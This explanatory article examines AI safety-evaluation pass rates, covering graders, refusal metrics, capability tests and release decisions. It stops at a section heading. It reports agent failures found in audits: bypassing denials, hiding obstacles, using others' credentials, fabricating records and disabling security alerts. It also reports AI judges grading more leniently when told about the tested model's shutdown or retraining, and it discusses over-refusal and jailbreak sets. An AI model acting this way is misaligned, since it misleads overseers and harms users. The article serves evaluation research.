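# Pass Rates on Internal AI Safety Evaluations as Evidence of Deployment Readiness

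## What a safety pass rate is and how it enters a release decision

Companies that build large AI models test each new version before they release it. Some tests measure skill, such as whether the model can write working code, and others measure safety. In many safety tests, the developer gives the model prompts that could draw out harmful answers and labels each answer acceptable or unacceptable. The pass rate is the share of answers labeled acceptable. A developer's own collection of such tests is its safety suite. The developer publishes the results with the model in a report called a system card (xAI and Google call it a "model card").

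Developers use pass rates, along with other evidence, to decide whether a model is ready for public release. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page of test results, describes the scores as "one part of our decision making" about safety and deployment. How much weight a pass rate deserves depends on what it measures. If a new model scores 0.95 where its predecessor scored 0.90, it may do less harm in use, but the increase may also reflect easier prompts or a more lenient grader. Interpreting the increase therefore requires knowing how the developer produced the scores.

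### From prompts to a decision

The work begins with a choice of prompts. Developers draw on several kinds, often within one system card:

- Standard prompts ask for disallowed content, meaning output that the developer's own policy forbids. Recent models pass nearly all of OpenAI's older standard set, so the company now reports a harder one.
- Challenging prompts come from real use. OpenAI picks them because earlier models handled them badly.
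- Representative prompts are a broad sample of production traffic, the conversations and tasks that real users bring to a released model.
- Synthetic prompts cover requests that seldom turn up in real traffic. For xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company constructed queries with plain criminal intent and translated them into several languages, which made thousands in all.
- Adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, try to trick the model out of its safety training. Some come from a fixed list, others from an attacker that adapts over many turns.
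- Simulated users hold long conversations about matters such as self-harm, where trouble may appear only late in the exchange.
- Benign prompts touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer. They catch a model that refuses too much.

The choice of prompts can change the result greatly. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model scores 0.822 for harassment on challenging prompts, a failure rate of nearly 18%. OpenAI also ran a deployment simulation for the card. It took real conversations with the previous model, had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each, and labelled the answers automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially break the harassment policy. The first figure is more than 300 times the second. OpenAI calls the simulation experimental and says some of its estimates have significant biases, but even a large bias would leave the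 two figures far apart.

Next the candidate model answers the prompts. Its settings matter because many current models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they reply. OpenAI explains in *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys because the vast majority of use happens at that setting. Its ordinary tests score only the model's last reply in a conversation, while its tests with simulated users score every reply.

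A grader, usually another AI model, then labels each answer, and its mistakes directly affect the score. For example, OpenAI traced a low score for hate in GPT-5.5 to translation requests that broke no policy.

The arithmetic is short. If a category holds *n* prompts, and the grader gives answer *i* a mark *g*ᵢ of 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable, then

pass rate = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *n*.

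A plain average like this counts a mild breach the same as a severe one. OpenAI partly compensates by reporting separate figures for higher-severity categories on its hub.

A category score means little alone, so the developer compares it with the previous model's score. Because policies, graders and prompts change between releases, OpenAI reruns older models on the current version of the test and warns that figures from different system cards are generally not comparable. It also applies a significance test to separate real changes from noise.

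People then decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how this happened for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two models of September 2026. Staff wrote an internal report on safeguards, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar process, in which specialist teams report on dangerous capabilities, a separate team critiques the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide what level of protection the model requires.

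Both procedures centre on severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A pass rate for hate speech or gore is much less closely tied to the final decision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) says the company tests for such content to make sure that the model's underlying behaviour meets "our safety bar", but it gives no number for the bar.

### Would it, and could it?

The discussion so far concerns how a model behaves when somebody asks for something harmful. Safety suites also contain tests of dangerous capability, which measure whether a model could help with tasks such as a virology experiment or a network intrusion if it tried, so a high score on these tests is a bad result.

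Some pass rates measure a model's success at a dangerous task, so a reader skimming for pass rates could easily mistake a worrying result for a good one. For the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI tested the model on thirteen simulated computer networks and counted a scenario as passed if the model carried out the attack at least once in 16 trials. GPT-5.5 Instant passed ten of the thirteen, a "combined pass rate" of 76.9%, and the stronger GPT-5.5 passed twelve.

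Developers also run the two kinds of test under opposite conditions. A behaviour test should resemble normal use, whereas a capability test should find the most that the model can do, so OpenAI sets reasoning effort to the maximum and xAI removes its safeguards. Anthropic goes further and tests "helpful-only" versions without the training that makes the model refuse. It also tests snapshots from various points in training and includes all their scores in its capability assessment, whichever version it releases. In a multiple-choice test on biological weapons work, OpenAI calculated one score that counts refusals as correct answers, because the model may know what it declines to say. GPT-5.5 Instant scored just above the expert baseline of 80% with refusals included and below it without them.

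Capability tests have published reference lines, usually the performance of human experts, but a model's scores against them don't determine how the company classifies its risk. GPT-5.5 Instant beat the experts on one biology test, straddled the expert baseline on the test with the refusals, and fell below it on two more. OpenAI still treated the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry. For Claude Opus 4.6, scores below certain thresholds would have been enough for Anthropic to rule out a higher risk level for autonomous AI research. The model roughly reached those thresholds, and Anthropic still ruled out the higher level, relying mainly on qualitative impressions of the model and a survey of its own employees.

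A capability score measures what a model could do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its capability levels as those at which a model could pose severe risk "without additional mitigations". xAI likewise cautions that a high score on its weapons-knowledge tests means greater capability and "not necessarily increased risk". Its more recent *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) still reports separate assessments of safety-relevant behaviours and dual-use capabilities.

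Safety pass rates and capability scores have to be interpreted together. A model that answers one weapons question in a hundred is a minor problem if its answers are useless to a weapons maker, but a serious one if it can correct a virologist's protocol. Both models would have a pass rate of 0.99. If a new model is more capable than the old one, risk can therefore rise even when the pass rate stays the same.

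### The model alone and the product around it

People who use ChatGPT or Claude interact with a model surrounded by system-level safeguards, including filters on inputs and outputs, monitors that interrupt conversations, and account controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the company's safety approach as a series of layers, starting with the model's trained refusals, then classifiers that monitor traffic, then detection after the fact.

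A safety test may measure the model alone or the model together with its safeguards. OpenAI runs its disallowed-content tests on the bare model, which is a sensible way to find out whether training has made the model better or worse but doesn't show what users will actually receive. The biology results for GPT-5.5 Instant show how much the two can differ. On a hard synthetic set, the bare model gave a safe response in only 48.1% of cases, against 81.3% for GPT-5.5 and 89.4% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Because the first scores had dropped, OpenAI ran the test again with its automated monitors switched on, and the figure for GPT-5.5 Instant rose to 92.3%.

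The monitors caught about 85% of what the model let through, but 7.7% of the hard cases still got past, roughly three times the figure for GPT-5.4 Thinking under the same arrangement (2.6%). Someone who saw only the result without monitors would probably have called the model unfit for release. The result with monitors would not, by itself, have shown how much the product now depended on them.

Capability results also depend on whether safeguards are in place. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most of its cyber tests when run without safeguards, but about equal when run with safeguards.

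A product test can give a lower figure than a test of the bare model. OpenAI reports that the bare GPT-6 Astra model responded safely to 99.8% of the severe prompts in OpenAI's own biology set. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested a version with safeguards on its own prompts, and that version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The two figures are not directly comparable because the prompts differ, and the criteria for what should be refused may differ too.

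### One idea, several metrics

Safety pass rates have no common unit. OpenAI's main metric has long been not_unsafe, the share of answers that contain nothing OpenAI's policy forbids. A second metric, not_overrefuse, is the share of benign requests that the model fulfils. It is needed because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on not_unsafe. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI renamed the main metric "safe completion rate" and now counts the model's actions as well as its words, because the newer models also operate software for users.

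Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had an overall harmless response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29 points) on single English prompts that clearly violate the usage policy. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 99.78%, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. The commentator considers this test saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between models, and looks instead at refusals of benign requests, which rose from 0.13% for Opus 4.1 to 0.23% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic's July 2026 summary for Claude Opus 5 reports both high harmless response rates and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

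xAI counts in the other direction. Its metric is the rate at which the model answers queries that it should have refused, so lower is better. xAI gives 0.00 for Grok 4 on plain harmful requests and 0.01 or less under jailbreaks. It reports these figures for the versions it serves to customers, and credits a refusal policy in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) with much of the effect. The result therefore describes something closer to a product than OpenAI's bare-model scores do.

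Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports each automated test result only as a percentage increase or decrease from an earlier model. Readers can tell whether the new model does better or worse, but not how often either model fails.

These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the companies. An OpenAI score of 0.80 on prompts that defeated earlier models might reflect safer behaviour than a score of 0.99 on prompts that any recent model would refuse. The informative comparison is between two models on the same test, with the same grader, at the same time.

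### A release with falling scores

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May 2026 as the default model in ChatGPT, available to everyone. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), puts the number of people using its Instant models in the hundreds of millions. The table gives disallowed-content scores for the new model and for GPT-5.3 Instant, which it replaced. The scores use the not_unsafe metric and come from challenging prompts run with safeguards off. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change at launch. The last two columns give both models' scores from August, when OpenAI retested them for the GPT-5.6 card.

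| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | Change | GPT-5.3 Instant, August | GPT-5.5 Instant, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.925 | 0.934 | +0.009 | 0.901 | 0.913 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.927 | 0.957 | +0.030 | 0.934 | 0.957 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | −0.057 | 0.943 | 0.925 |
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | −0.077 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.878 | −0.006 | 0.846 | 0.844 |
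| Gore | 0.867 | 0.703 | −0.164* | 0.812 | 0.604 |
| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.806 | −0.051* | 0.888 | 0.836 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.845 | 0.810 | −0.035 | 0.872 | 0.829 |

Six of the eight scores fell at launch. OpenAI describes the new model as comparable to the old one except on gore and sexual content, where the changes were significant. "Comparable" means that the test did not detect a difference between the two models, which does not establish that they are equally safe. Some of the prompt sets may be small. For instance, the published extremism scores are all consistent with a set of 53 prompts. If the set is that size, the fall from 1.000 to 0.943 is a difference of three answers.

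The failure rate on gore prompts more than doubled, from 13.3% to 29.7%. OpenAI released the model anyway and pointed to safeguards outside it. A system-level mitigation is meant to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users, and other protections restrict both sexual content and gore for users OpenAI believes to be under 18. OpenAI names no added protection against gore for adults. It also gives no score for the model with these safeguards in place, although it did for biology, so outsiders cannot check how well they work.

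Other evidence was mixed. The model made fewer factual errors than its predecessor. It was less resistant to jailbreaks, but OpenAI called that result "directional rather than definitive" because it was still revising the test. Scores for simulated conversations about emotional reliance fell from 0.995 to 0.963, which was not significant, and OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on live traffic.

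OpenAI does not explain how it weighed all this. It could argue that the prompts are deliberately hard, that gore in a chat window does less damage than help with a weapon, and that a filter covers the worst of the sexual content. A critic could answer that OpenAI built the test from real people's conversations with its models, and that the new model did worse on it. The pass rate is compatible with both positions. It shows roughly where the new model did worse, but how much that matters depends on severity, exposure and the strength of the filters, which no disallowed-content score measures.

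In the August figures, both models score 1.000 on hate, so the drop of almost eight points reported in May, the second-largest at the time, disappeared when OpenAI measured again. The falls on gore and sexual content appeared again, which is decent evidence that they were real. By then OpenAI had also updated the model twice. The gore score rose from 0.604 to 0.797 and then 0.827, and the sexual content score rose above 0.96. The first update seems to be the one that Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* described, based on the release notes, as an improvement in style and readability. GPT-5.6 Sol, in August, then showed significant falls in the same two categories, to 0.765 and 0.914. OpenAI cited the same safeguards in its explanation and again released the model. Anthropic has also reported uneven results. In September, it called the standard safety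 results for Claude Mythos 5.1 "mixed" compared with Mythos 5.

Scores also jump upward, and GPT-6 Astra is an extreme case. On a fixed set of jailbreaks seeking high-risk biological help, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the time and Astra 97.3%. Part of the gap comes from how OpenAI made the set. Attacking models wrote the prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models, so low refusal rates from those models were expected. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which suggests a real gain in robustness. For GPT-6 Luna, a smaller related model whose scores also rose steeply, OpenAI concedes that some of the improvement may reflect a broader tendency to refuse, including legitimate requests. Interpreting such a rise as a fall in risk requires working out how much of it comes from the choice of prompts, greater robustness, and broader refusal.

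## What counts as a pass: refusals, harm and the grader

A model can raise its score by refusing more requests, because graders usually count a refusal as an acceptable answer. Refusing is right for a request such as a recipe for nerve gas, and a refusal is easier to recognise than a subtly dangerous paragraph about chemistry. But many sensitive questions deserve an answer, and this rule gives a model credit for wrongly refusing them.

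Psychologists faced this kind of problem long ago with intelligence tests. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The construct is the underlying quality, such as intelligence or safety, which nobody can observe directly. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking what the testers in any safety evaluation actually measured and what claims that supports. In one of the essay's examples, researchers claim that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it, but the cells might instead be breaking the protein down faster. A refusal rate leaves a similar gap, because the developer has counted how often the model declined but wants to claim that the model is safe.

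### Testing the refusal rate

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging AI evaluations, divides validity into several parts, and the refusal rate has problems with two of them. Discriminant validity is a test's ability to separate things that ought to be distinct, and a refusal rate can't separate a model that recognises danger from one that is merely unhelpful. External validity is how far a result carries over to other settings. A model that refuses a blunt request may still comply when a user works up to it over ten messages. The framework also covers the consequences of using a test. A foreseeable consequence here is that a developer who trains a model towards a high refusal rate will get one that refuses harmless requests.

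The clearest case is suicide, where a model that refuses every question has a perfect refusal rate but turns away students, worried parents and people who are thinking of killing themselves. Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm describes training Claude to respond to people in this last group with care and, where appropriate, to connect them with crisis support, neither of which a flat refusal does.

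Anthropic uses the same example in *Building strong safety evaluations*, its post of 13 November 2026 recommending how to build safety tests. Ryan's press account of the post, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company as writing that for a user in crisis "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". The post defines a safety evaluation as a measure of the model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including whether a reply makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be.

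Anthropic's definition is more demanding than a standard that only requires the absence of forbidden content. An empty reply to a desperate person would pass on OpenAI's not_unsafe metric unless the policy treated a failure to help as a violation. The same reply could fail under Anthropic's definition, because it may leave the person in more danger than a good answer would.

According to Ryan, Anthropic prioritises three steps: defining what to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting statistical uncertainty. It also recommends that measurement specialists work with experts in the relevant risk, so that someone who knows the subject decides what counts as a good answer. Developers should document their test settings, it says, so that others can reproduce the results.

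The newspaper Business Standard reports that the post also distinguishes observational tests, which examine how a model behaves, from causal tests, which examine whether a particular intervention changed the behaviour. Comparisons in system cards are mostly observational. A new model usually differs from the old one in training data, size and safety training all at once, so the developer cannot tell from a better score which of these caused the improvement.

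Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers applying to a $5 million grant programme, gives more specific advice. It advises testers to state what counts as a pass or a fail, include cases of differing severity and report them separately. As a rough guide, it suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for a simple single-turn test and at least 100 for a complex multi-turn one. If OpenAI's extremism set does contain 53 prompts, it is well short of both figures.

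All of this is a company's advice about its own work, and the company offers no experiment showing that tests built this way predict harm better. The argument about refusals doesn't need such an experiment, because it holds if refusing is the wrong answer to even one type of request.

### Two ways to fail

A model can fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which developers call over-refusal. Each failure needs its own rate, because a developer can usually reduce one by making the model more or less cautious, but this worsens the other. A developer can avoid this tradeoff only by making the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

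The harmful-compliance rate alone can't show whether a model has better judgement or is just more cautious. Anthropic claimed better judgement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model. *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* reports that the model made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals while keeping strong safeguards against truly harmful content. Without the claim about safeguards, the 45% would be little evidence of better judgement, because a model can also refuse less by complying with more harmful requests.

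Even a small over-refusal rate can also affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A stricter version cuts harmful compliance from 5% to 2% but raises over-refusal from 0.2% to 0.5%. It prevents 30 harmful answers and refuses 2,997 more harmless requests. That might be an excellent trade if the harmful requests concern biological weapons, but a poor one if they concern rude jokes. Neither rate measures severity, so somebody has to judge it separately.

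Models often have options between answering fully and refusing. In its post, Anthropic recommends that models engage with legitimate requests in biology and cybersecurity while withholding operational details that would enable an attack. Business Standard gives the example of a model that should refuse to help carry out a cyberattack but still explain how organisations can defend against one. A grader that recognises only refusal and compliance has no good label for an answer that explains the general principle but omits the operational details. To grade such an answer, it would have to judge what a reader could do with it, which takes more expertise than recognising a refusal.

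### One reply, a conversation, a sequence of actions

Developers also have to decide how much of an exchange the grader should judge. The simplest test, with one prompt and one reply, costs little and is easy to repeat, but it misses anything that develops gradually. In an example from Anthropic's post that Business Standard recounts, a user presents a romance scam, step by step, as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question could be well meant on its own, and only the whole conversation reveals the scam.

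Anthropic has one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model, so the conversation can differ from run to run. The tested model fails the whole conversation if any of its replies is inappropriate.

OpenAI's dynamic mental-health evaluations work in a similar way, but OpenAI grades every reply in the simulated conversations and reports the share that comply with policy. GPT-5.5 Instant, whose release-day scores fell in several categories, scored 0.999 for mental health, 0.963 for emotional reliance and 0.913 for self-harm.

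The share of replies that fail can be much lower than the share of conversations that contain a failure. For emotional reliance, 3.7% of replies failed. Suppose that every conversation has ten replies (OpenAI gives no length alongside the scores). The share of conversations with a failure could then be anywhere from 3.7%, if every reply in a bad conversation failed, to 37%, if each bad conversation had only one failure. In general, when a share *q* of replies fail and each conversation has *k* replies, the share of conversations with a failure is between *q* and *k* × *q*, capped at 100%. Anthropic's rule counts bad conversations directly, which is probably more relevant for a vulnerable user, since one terrible reply can do the damage.

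Averaging over messages also mixes easy replies with hard ones, since a long conversation contains many replies that any model would get right. OpenAI calls the simulated conversations more rigorous than its earlier multi-turn tests, yet GPT-5.5 Instant scored slightly higher on self-harm in them than on the challenging prompts (0.878). The comparison is loose because the prompts differ.

A developer who compares each model only with the one before it could also miss a slow decline. On simulated self-harm conversations, the Instant models scored 0.842 with version 5.1, 0.976 with version 5.2, and then 0.924 and 0.913. OpenAI calls the last score largely comparable to its predecessor, which is fair for a fall of 1.1 points. But the share of failing messages has more than tripled since version 5.2, from 2.4% to 8.7%.

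OpenAI's jailbreak test is stricter still, because it reports the defending model's worst-case success rate. OpenAI notes that with a large attack budget the grader has to be as robust as the model, and that it expects noisier results. For example, if a single flag counts as a failure, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers will fail a model that gives 100 safe answers about 63% of the time, assuming the grader's errors are independent.

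When a model acts as an agent, using software to carry out tasks, the text of its reply may be the least important thing to grade. Anthropic describes a coding agent that receives tools, a task and a working environment, and changes that environment as it works. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists failures that the company now tests for in agents, including bypassing an explicit denial, hiding an obstacle from the user, taking destructive action and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. In adversarial audits, OpenAI has also found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task and models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user. A grader needs the log of what the agent did, because it could easily pass such a run if it read only the closing message or looked only at the finished table of records.

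The grader also needs to know what the agent had permission to do. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. In the log, this might look like sabotage, obedience or an honest misreading. Averaging over the agent's commands doesn't help, because two hundred harmless ones don't make up for one that disables security alerts.

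Realistic agent tests can themselves cause harm, especially with safeguards off. Ryan reports that, after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access and added real-time monitoring to web-search tests that still need that access. These precautions seem sensible, but they also narrow the range of behaviour the company can test.

### How an AI grader works and how to check it

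Running thousands of prompts on every candidate model produces far more text than experts can read, so developers give most of the grading to another language model. The developer writes instructions that set out the policy and the allowed labels, adds the prompt and the answer, and asks for a verdict. A program converts the verdict to a 1 or a 0. Some developers instead use a classifier, a model trained only to sort text into safe and unsafe.

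To validate a grader, experts label a sample of answers and compare their labels with the grader's. The percentage of answers on which the two agree is misleading when unsafe answers are rare. If experts find 2% of answers unsafe, a grader that labels everything safe agrees with them 98% of the time, even though it catches no unsafe answers. A fairly good grader, which catches 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, scores only 0.6 points higher, at 98.6%.

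Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that two labellers would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The grader that labels everything safe gets a kappa of 0, and the fairly good one gets about 0.69. The catch rate and the false-flag rate are even more useful, because they show whether the grader tends to miss harmful responses or flag safe ones.

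Some grader errors are systematic. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's post warns that AI judges can favour longer answers and models from the same company, and may rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even when harmful information follows. The wellbeing guidance lists "circular AI-as-judge", in which a model grades itself or a related model, as a common fault and suggests using a different model for scoring.

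In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) give unusually detailed figures on graders' mistakes. They assembled 1,520 answers of four types and had three AI judges label each one. For answers to prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the table gives the share each judge labelled unsafe under neutral instructions.

| Judge | Safe, helpful answers | Refusals | Borderline harmful answers | Overtly harmful answers |
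|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.0% | 0.0% | 38.7% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 9.4% | 1.3% | 33.1% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.0% | 0.7% | 38.7% | 86.7% |

The judges flagged roughly one in ten of the answers that were meant to be safe and helpful, and almost none of the refusals. With judges like these, refusing is the surest way to pass, even if the written policy gives refusals no advantage, because a careful, useful answer may be wrongly flagged.

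These error rates probably overstate the problem at a large developer. All three judges are open models from 2024 or early 2025, and Gupta and colleagues labelled each answer according to how they had produced or selected it, so some of the "safe" answers may have deserved a flag. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report better figures for a newer system at Anthropic, in which Claude assesses each conversation straight after replying. On Claude Fable 5, this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures are measured against another AI system, so they don't count any harm that both systems miss. Anthropic uses the method to find misuse in real traffic, where having a model assess its own conversation is less worrying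 than it would be in a published safety score.

### Judges that know the stakes

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a judge's verdict depends on anything besides the answer. They kept the 1,520 answers fixed and changed one sentence in the judge's instructions. The neutral version mentioned no consequences. In the other three, the judge read that low scores would lead to the tested model being retrained, that low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its deployment to millions of users. Three judges scored every answer under all four versions, giving 18,240 judgements.

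The judges became more lenient. The largest shift came from DeepSeek-R1-32B on borderline answers, when the instructions mentioned release to millions of users. The share it labelled unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%, a drop of nearly a third. Gupta and colleagues had expected that sentence to make a judge stricter, since a mistake would reach more people. They also ran a keyword search on the judge's written reasoning and found no mention of the consequences in 4,560 judgements. The search could have missed an indirect reference, but a developer can't count on finding the bias by reading the grader's reasoning.

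The headline figure is the largest of many, so it exaggerates the typical effect. It is also based on only about 15 answers out of roughly 150. Across the study, 58 of 72 comparisons showed a lenient shift or none, and Gupta and colleagues put the probability of such a result by chance below 0.1%. That calculation favors their hypothesis because it counts zero shifts as lenient, includes refusals that the judges hardly ever flagged in the first place, and treats comparisons that share a baseline as independent. Still, all three judges became more lenient on borderline HarmBench answers under every version that mentioned consequences, so the direction of the effect looks real.

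This particular problem is easily fixed by leaving the consequences out of the grader's instructions. The wider problem is that a sentence with no bearing on the answers changed the failure rate by several points, as much as many of the differences between successive models in system cards. A developer who edits the grader's instructions between releases may change the score without noticing.

### A rubric for each prompt

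A grader with general instructions has to interpret "unsafe" afresh for each question. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the grader moved the measured success rate of attacks by nearly 30 points. The paper's system, DiagSafe, gives the grader a separate rubric for every prompt.

Each prompt's rubric has an average of 4.5 safety items, each describing a specific harm an answer might cause. Items also include exemptions, such as objective discussion of a concept or common legal knowledge, to keep the grader from flagging harmless answers. An answer is unsafe if it triggers at least one item and no exemption applies. The grader uses eight more items to score usefulness from 0 to 3, and a bare refusal scores 1.

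One prompt in the set asks the model to play a warm, charming man who tells young women about inhaling gas from cream canisters. Two models refused. One gave only a brief refusal, while the other warned of the health risks and suggested making a dessert. A third described the sensation but emphasized the nerve damage. The grader marked all three answers safe, and a binary label would not distinguish them. The unsafe answers also ranged from a pleasant description with too little warning to production steps and places to buy the canisters.

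Li and colleagues checked the method against human labels on 236 answers. The grader agreed with the human labels on 95.34% of answers when it used rubrics (11 disagreements) and 87.29% when it used a general safety prompt (30 disagreements). A longer description of the relevant policy did not help (86.86%), so the gain seems to come from fitting the criteria to the prompt. Different AI judges using the rubrics also agreed well with one another, with a kappa of 0.864.

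These results come from the team that built the system, and in the main configuration one model, Hy3, both wrote the rubrics and did the grading. Experts reviewed 252 rubrics and rejected only one, but a rubric can still miss kinds of harm that its writer did not foresee. Because the prompts are harmful by design, the usefulness score mostly separates good refusals from poor ones. Measuring how often a model refuses innocent people requires a set of innocent requests.

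### When a better grader looks like a safer model

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 2% of the time, and the grader catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the safe answers. Out of 10,000 answers, the grader flags 160 of the 200 unsafe ones and 98 of the 9,800 safe ones. The developer sees 258 failures and measures a failure rate of 2.58%.

With *u* for the true unsafe rate, *s* for the share of unsafe answers that the grader catches and *f* for the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, the calculation is

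measured failure rate = *u* × *s* + (1 − *u*) × *f*.

The next table changes one of these quantities at a time.

| Case | True unsafe rate | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers wrongly flagged | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 80% | 1% | 2.58% |
| Safer model | 1% | 80% | 1% | 1.79% |
| Grader with fewer false flags | 2% | 80% | 0.2% | 1.80% |
| Grader that misses more | 2% | 40% | 1% | 1.78% |

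A system card would report a pass rate of 98.2% for each of the last three rows. In one, the model has become twice as safe. In another, the grader has improved and the model hasn't changed. In the last, the score has gone up because the grader has become much worse.

The measured failure rate understates the real improvement. Unsafe behaviour fell by half, but the measured rate fell by less than a third because the false flags remained. A perfectly safe model would still have a measured failure rate of 1% with this grader.

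A developer who knows the grader's error rates can work backwards to the true rate:

*u* = (measured failure rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

For the starting point, this gives (0.0258 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.02, which is the true rate. The correction depends heavily on *f*. If the developer estimated the false-flag rate at 0.5% when it was really 1%, the formula would give 2.6% instead of 2%.

Regrading the old model's answers with the new grader makes the two models' scores mostly comparable, because the same grader then produces both. But the grader's error rates can still differ between models. For example, if the new model adds a warning to every answer and the grader is too lenient on answers with warnings, the new model's score will be inflated. Experts therefore need to label answers from both models.

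Experts also need to read answers that the grader passed. In the starting case, the grader flags 258 answers and passes 9,742, of which 40 are unsafe. Experts who review only the flagged answers will find all 98 false flags but none of the 40 misses. They would have to read about 240 randomly chosen passed answers, on average, to find one miss.

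## From a test score to a failure rate in use

Even with a perfect grader, a pass rate describes only the prompts in the test, and the prompts in most safety suites differ greatly from what users send. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.5 Instant card that error rates on its challenging prompts "are not representative of average production traffic". To estimate a failure rate in use from such a score, a developer has to know how often each kind of prompt occurs in use and run enough trials to detect failures that may be thousands of times rarer than those in the test.

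### Weighting prompts by how often they occur

Suppose a developer sorts its traffic into *m* types of prompt. If type *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of the traffic, and the model fails on a share *f*ᵢ of those prompts, then

failure rate in use = *w*₁ × *f*₁ + *w*₂ × *f*₂ + … + *w*ₘ × *f*ₘ.

Suppose hard prompts make up 0.1% of traffic, and the model fails on 10% of them but on only 0.001% of the rest. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are hard and produce 10 failures. The other 99,900 produce about one more, so the failure rate in use is about 11 per 100,000. The model's score on the hard prompts is 0.90, and someone who mistook that for its pass rate in use would expect 10,000 failures, about 900 times too many.

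The table changes one quantity at a time.

| Case | Hard prompts' share of traffic | Failures on hard prompts | Failures on the rest | Score on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1% | 10% | 0.001% | 0.90 | 11 |
| More hard prompts | 0.2% | 10% | 0.001% | 0.90 | 21 |
| Model better on hard prompts | 0.1% | 5% | 0.001% | 0.95 | 6 |
| Model worse on ordinary prompts | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.90 | 20 |

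In the second row, perhaps a new jailbreak has spread online. Failures nearly double, but the score stays the same because neither the model nor the test has changed. In the last row, the model has become ten times worse on ordinary prompts, which also nearly doubles the failures. The score doesn't reflect this because the test contains no ordinary prompts.

The shares are hard to estimate, especially the attackers' share, because attackers change their methods when a model changes. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on estimating rare failures, therefore treats the adversarial share of traffic as an adjustable number and scales the jailbreak rate in proportion to it. The paper's reason is that public test sets are too narrow to represent real users. JailbreakBench, for example, covers about 200 distinct behaviours, and even about 2,000 with added variants were too few. The resulting estimate is conditional,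 and its accuracy depends on the share assumed.

OpenAI makes a cruder correction in its test for gender bias. It chose more than 600 prompts to be about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, so it divides the result by ten and reports 0.0101 for GPT-5.5 Instant. But OpenAI picked the prompts because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased answers to them, so the right divisor for a newer model could be quite different.

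Conventional software has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that test cases predict reliability in operation only if they are statistically representative of the inputs the program will receive. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. A chatbot may likewise need a new failure rate estimate if its users change from office workers to teenagers, even if the model stays the same.

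### How much a clean run can show

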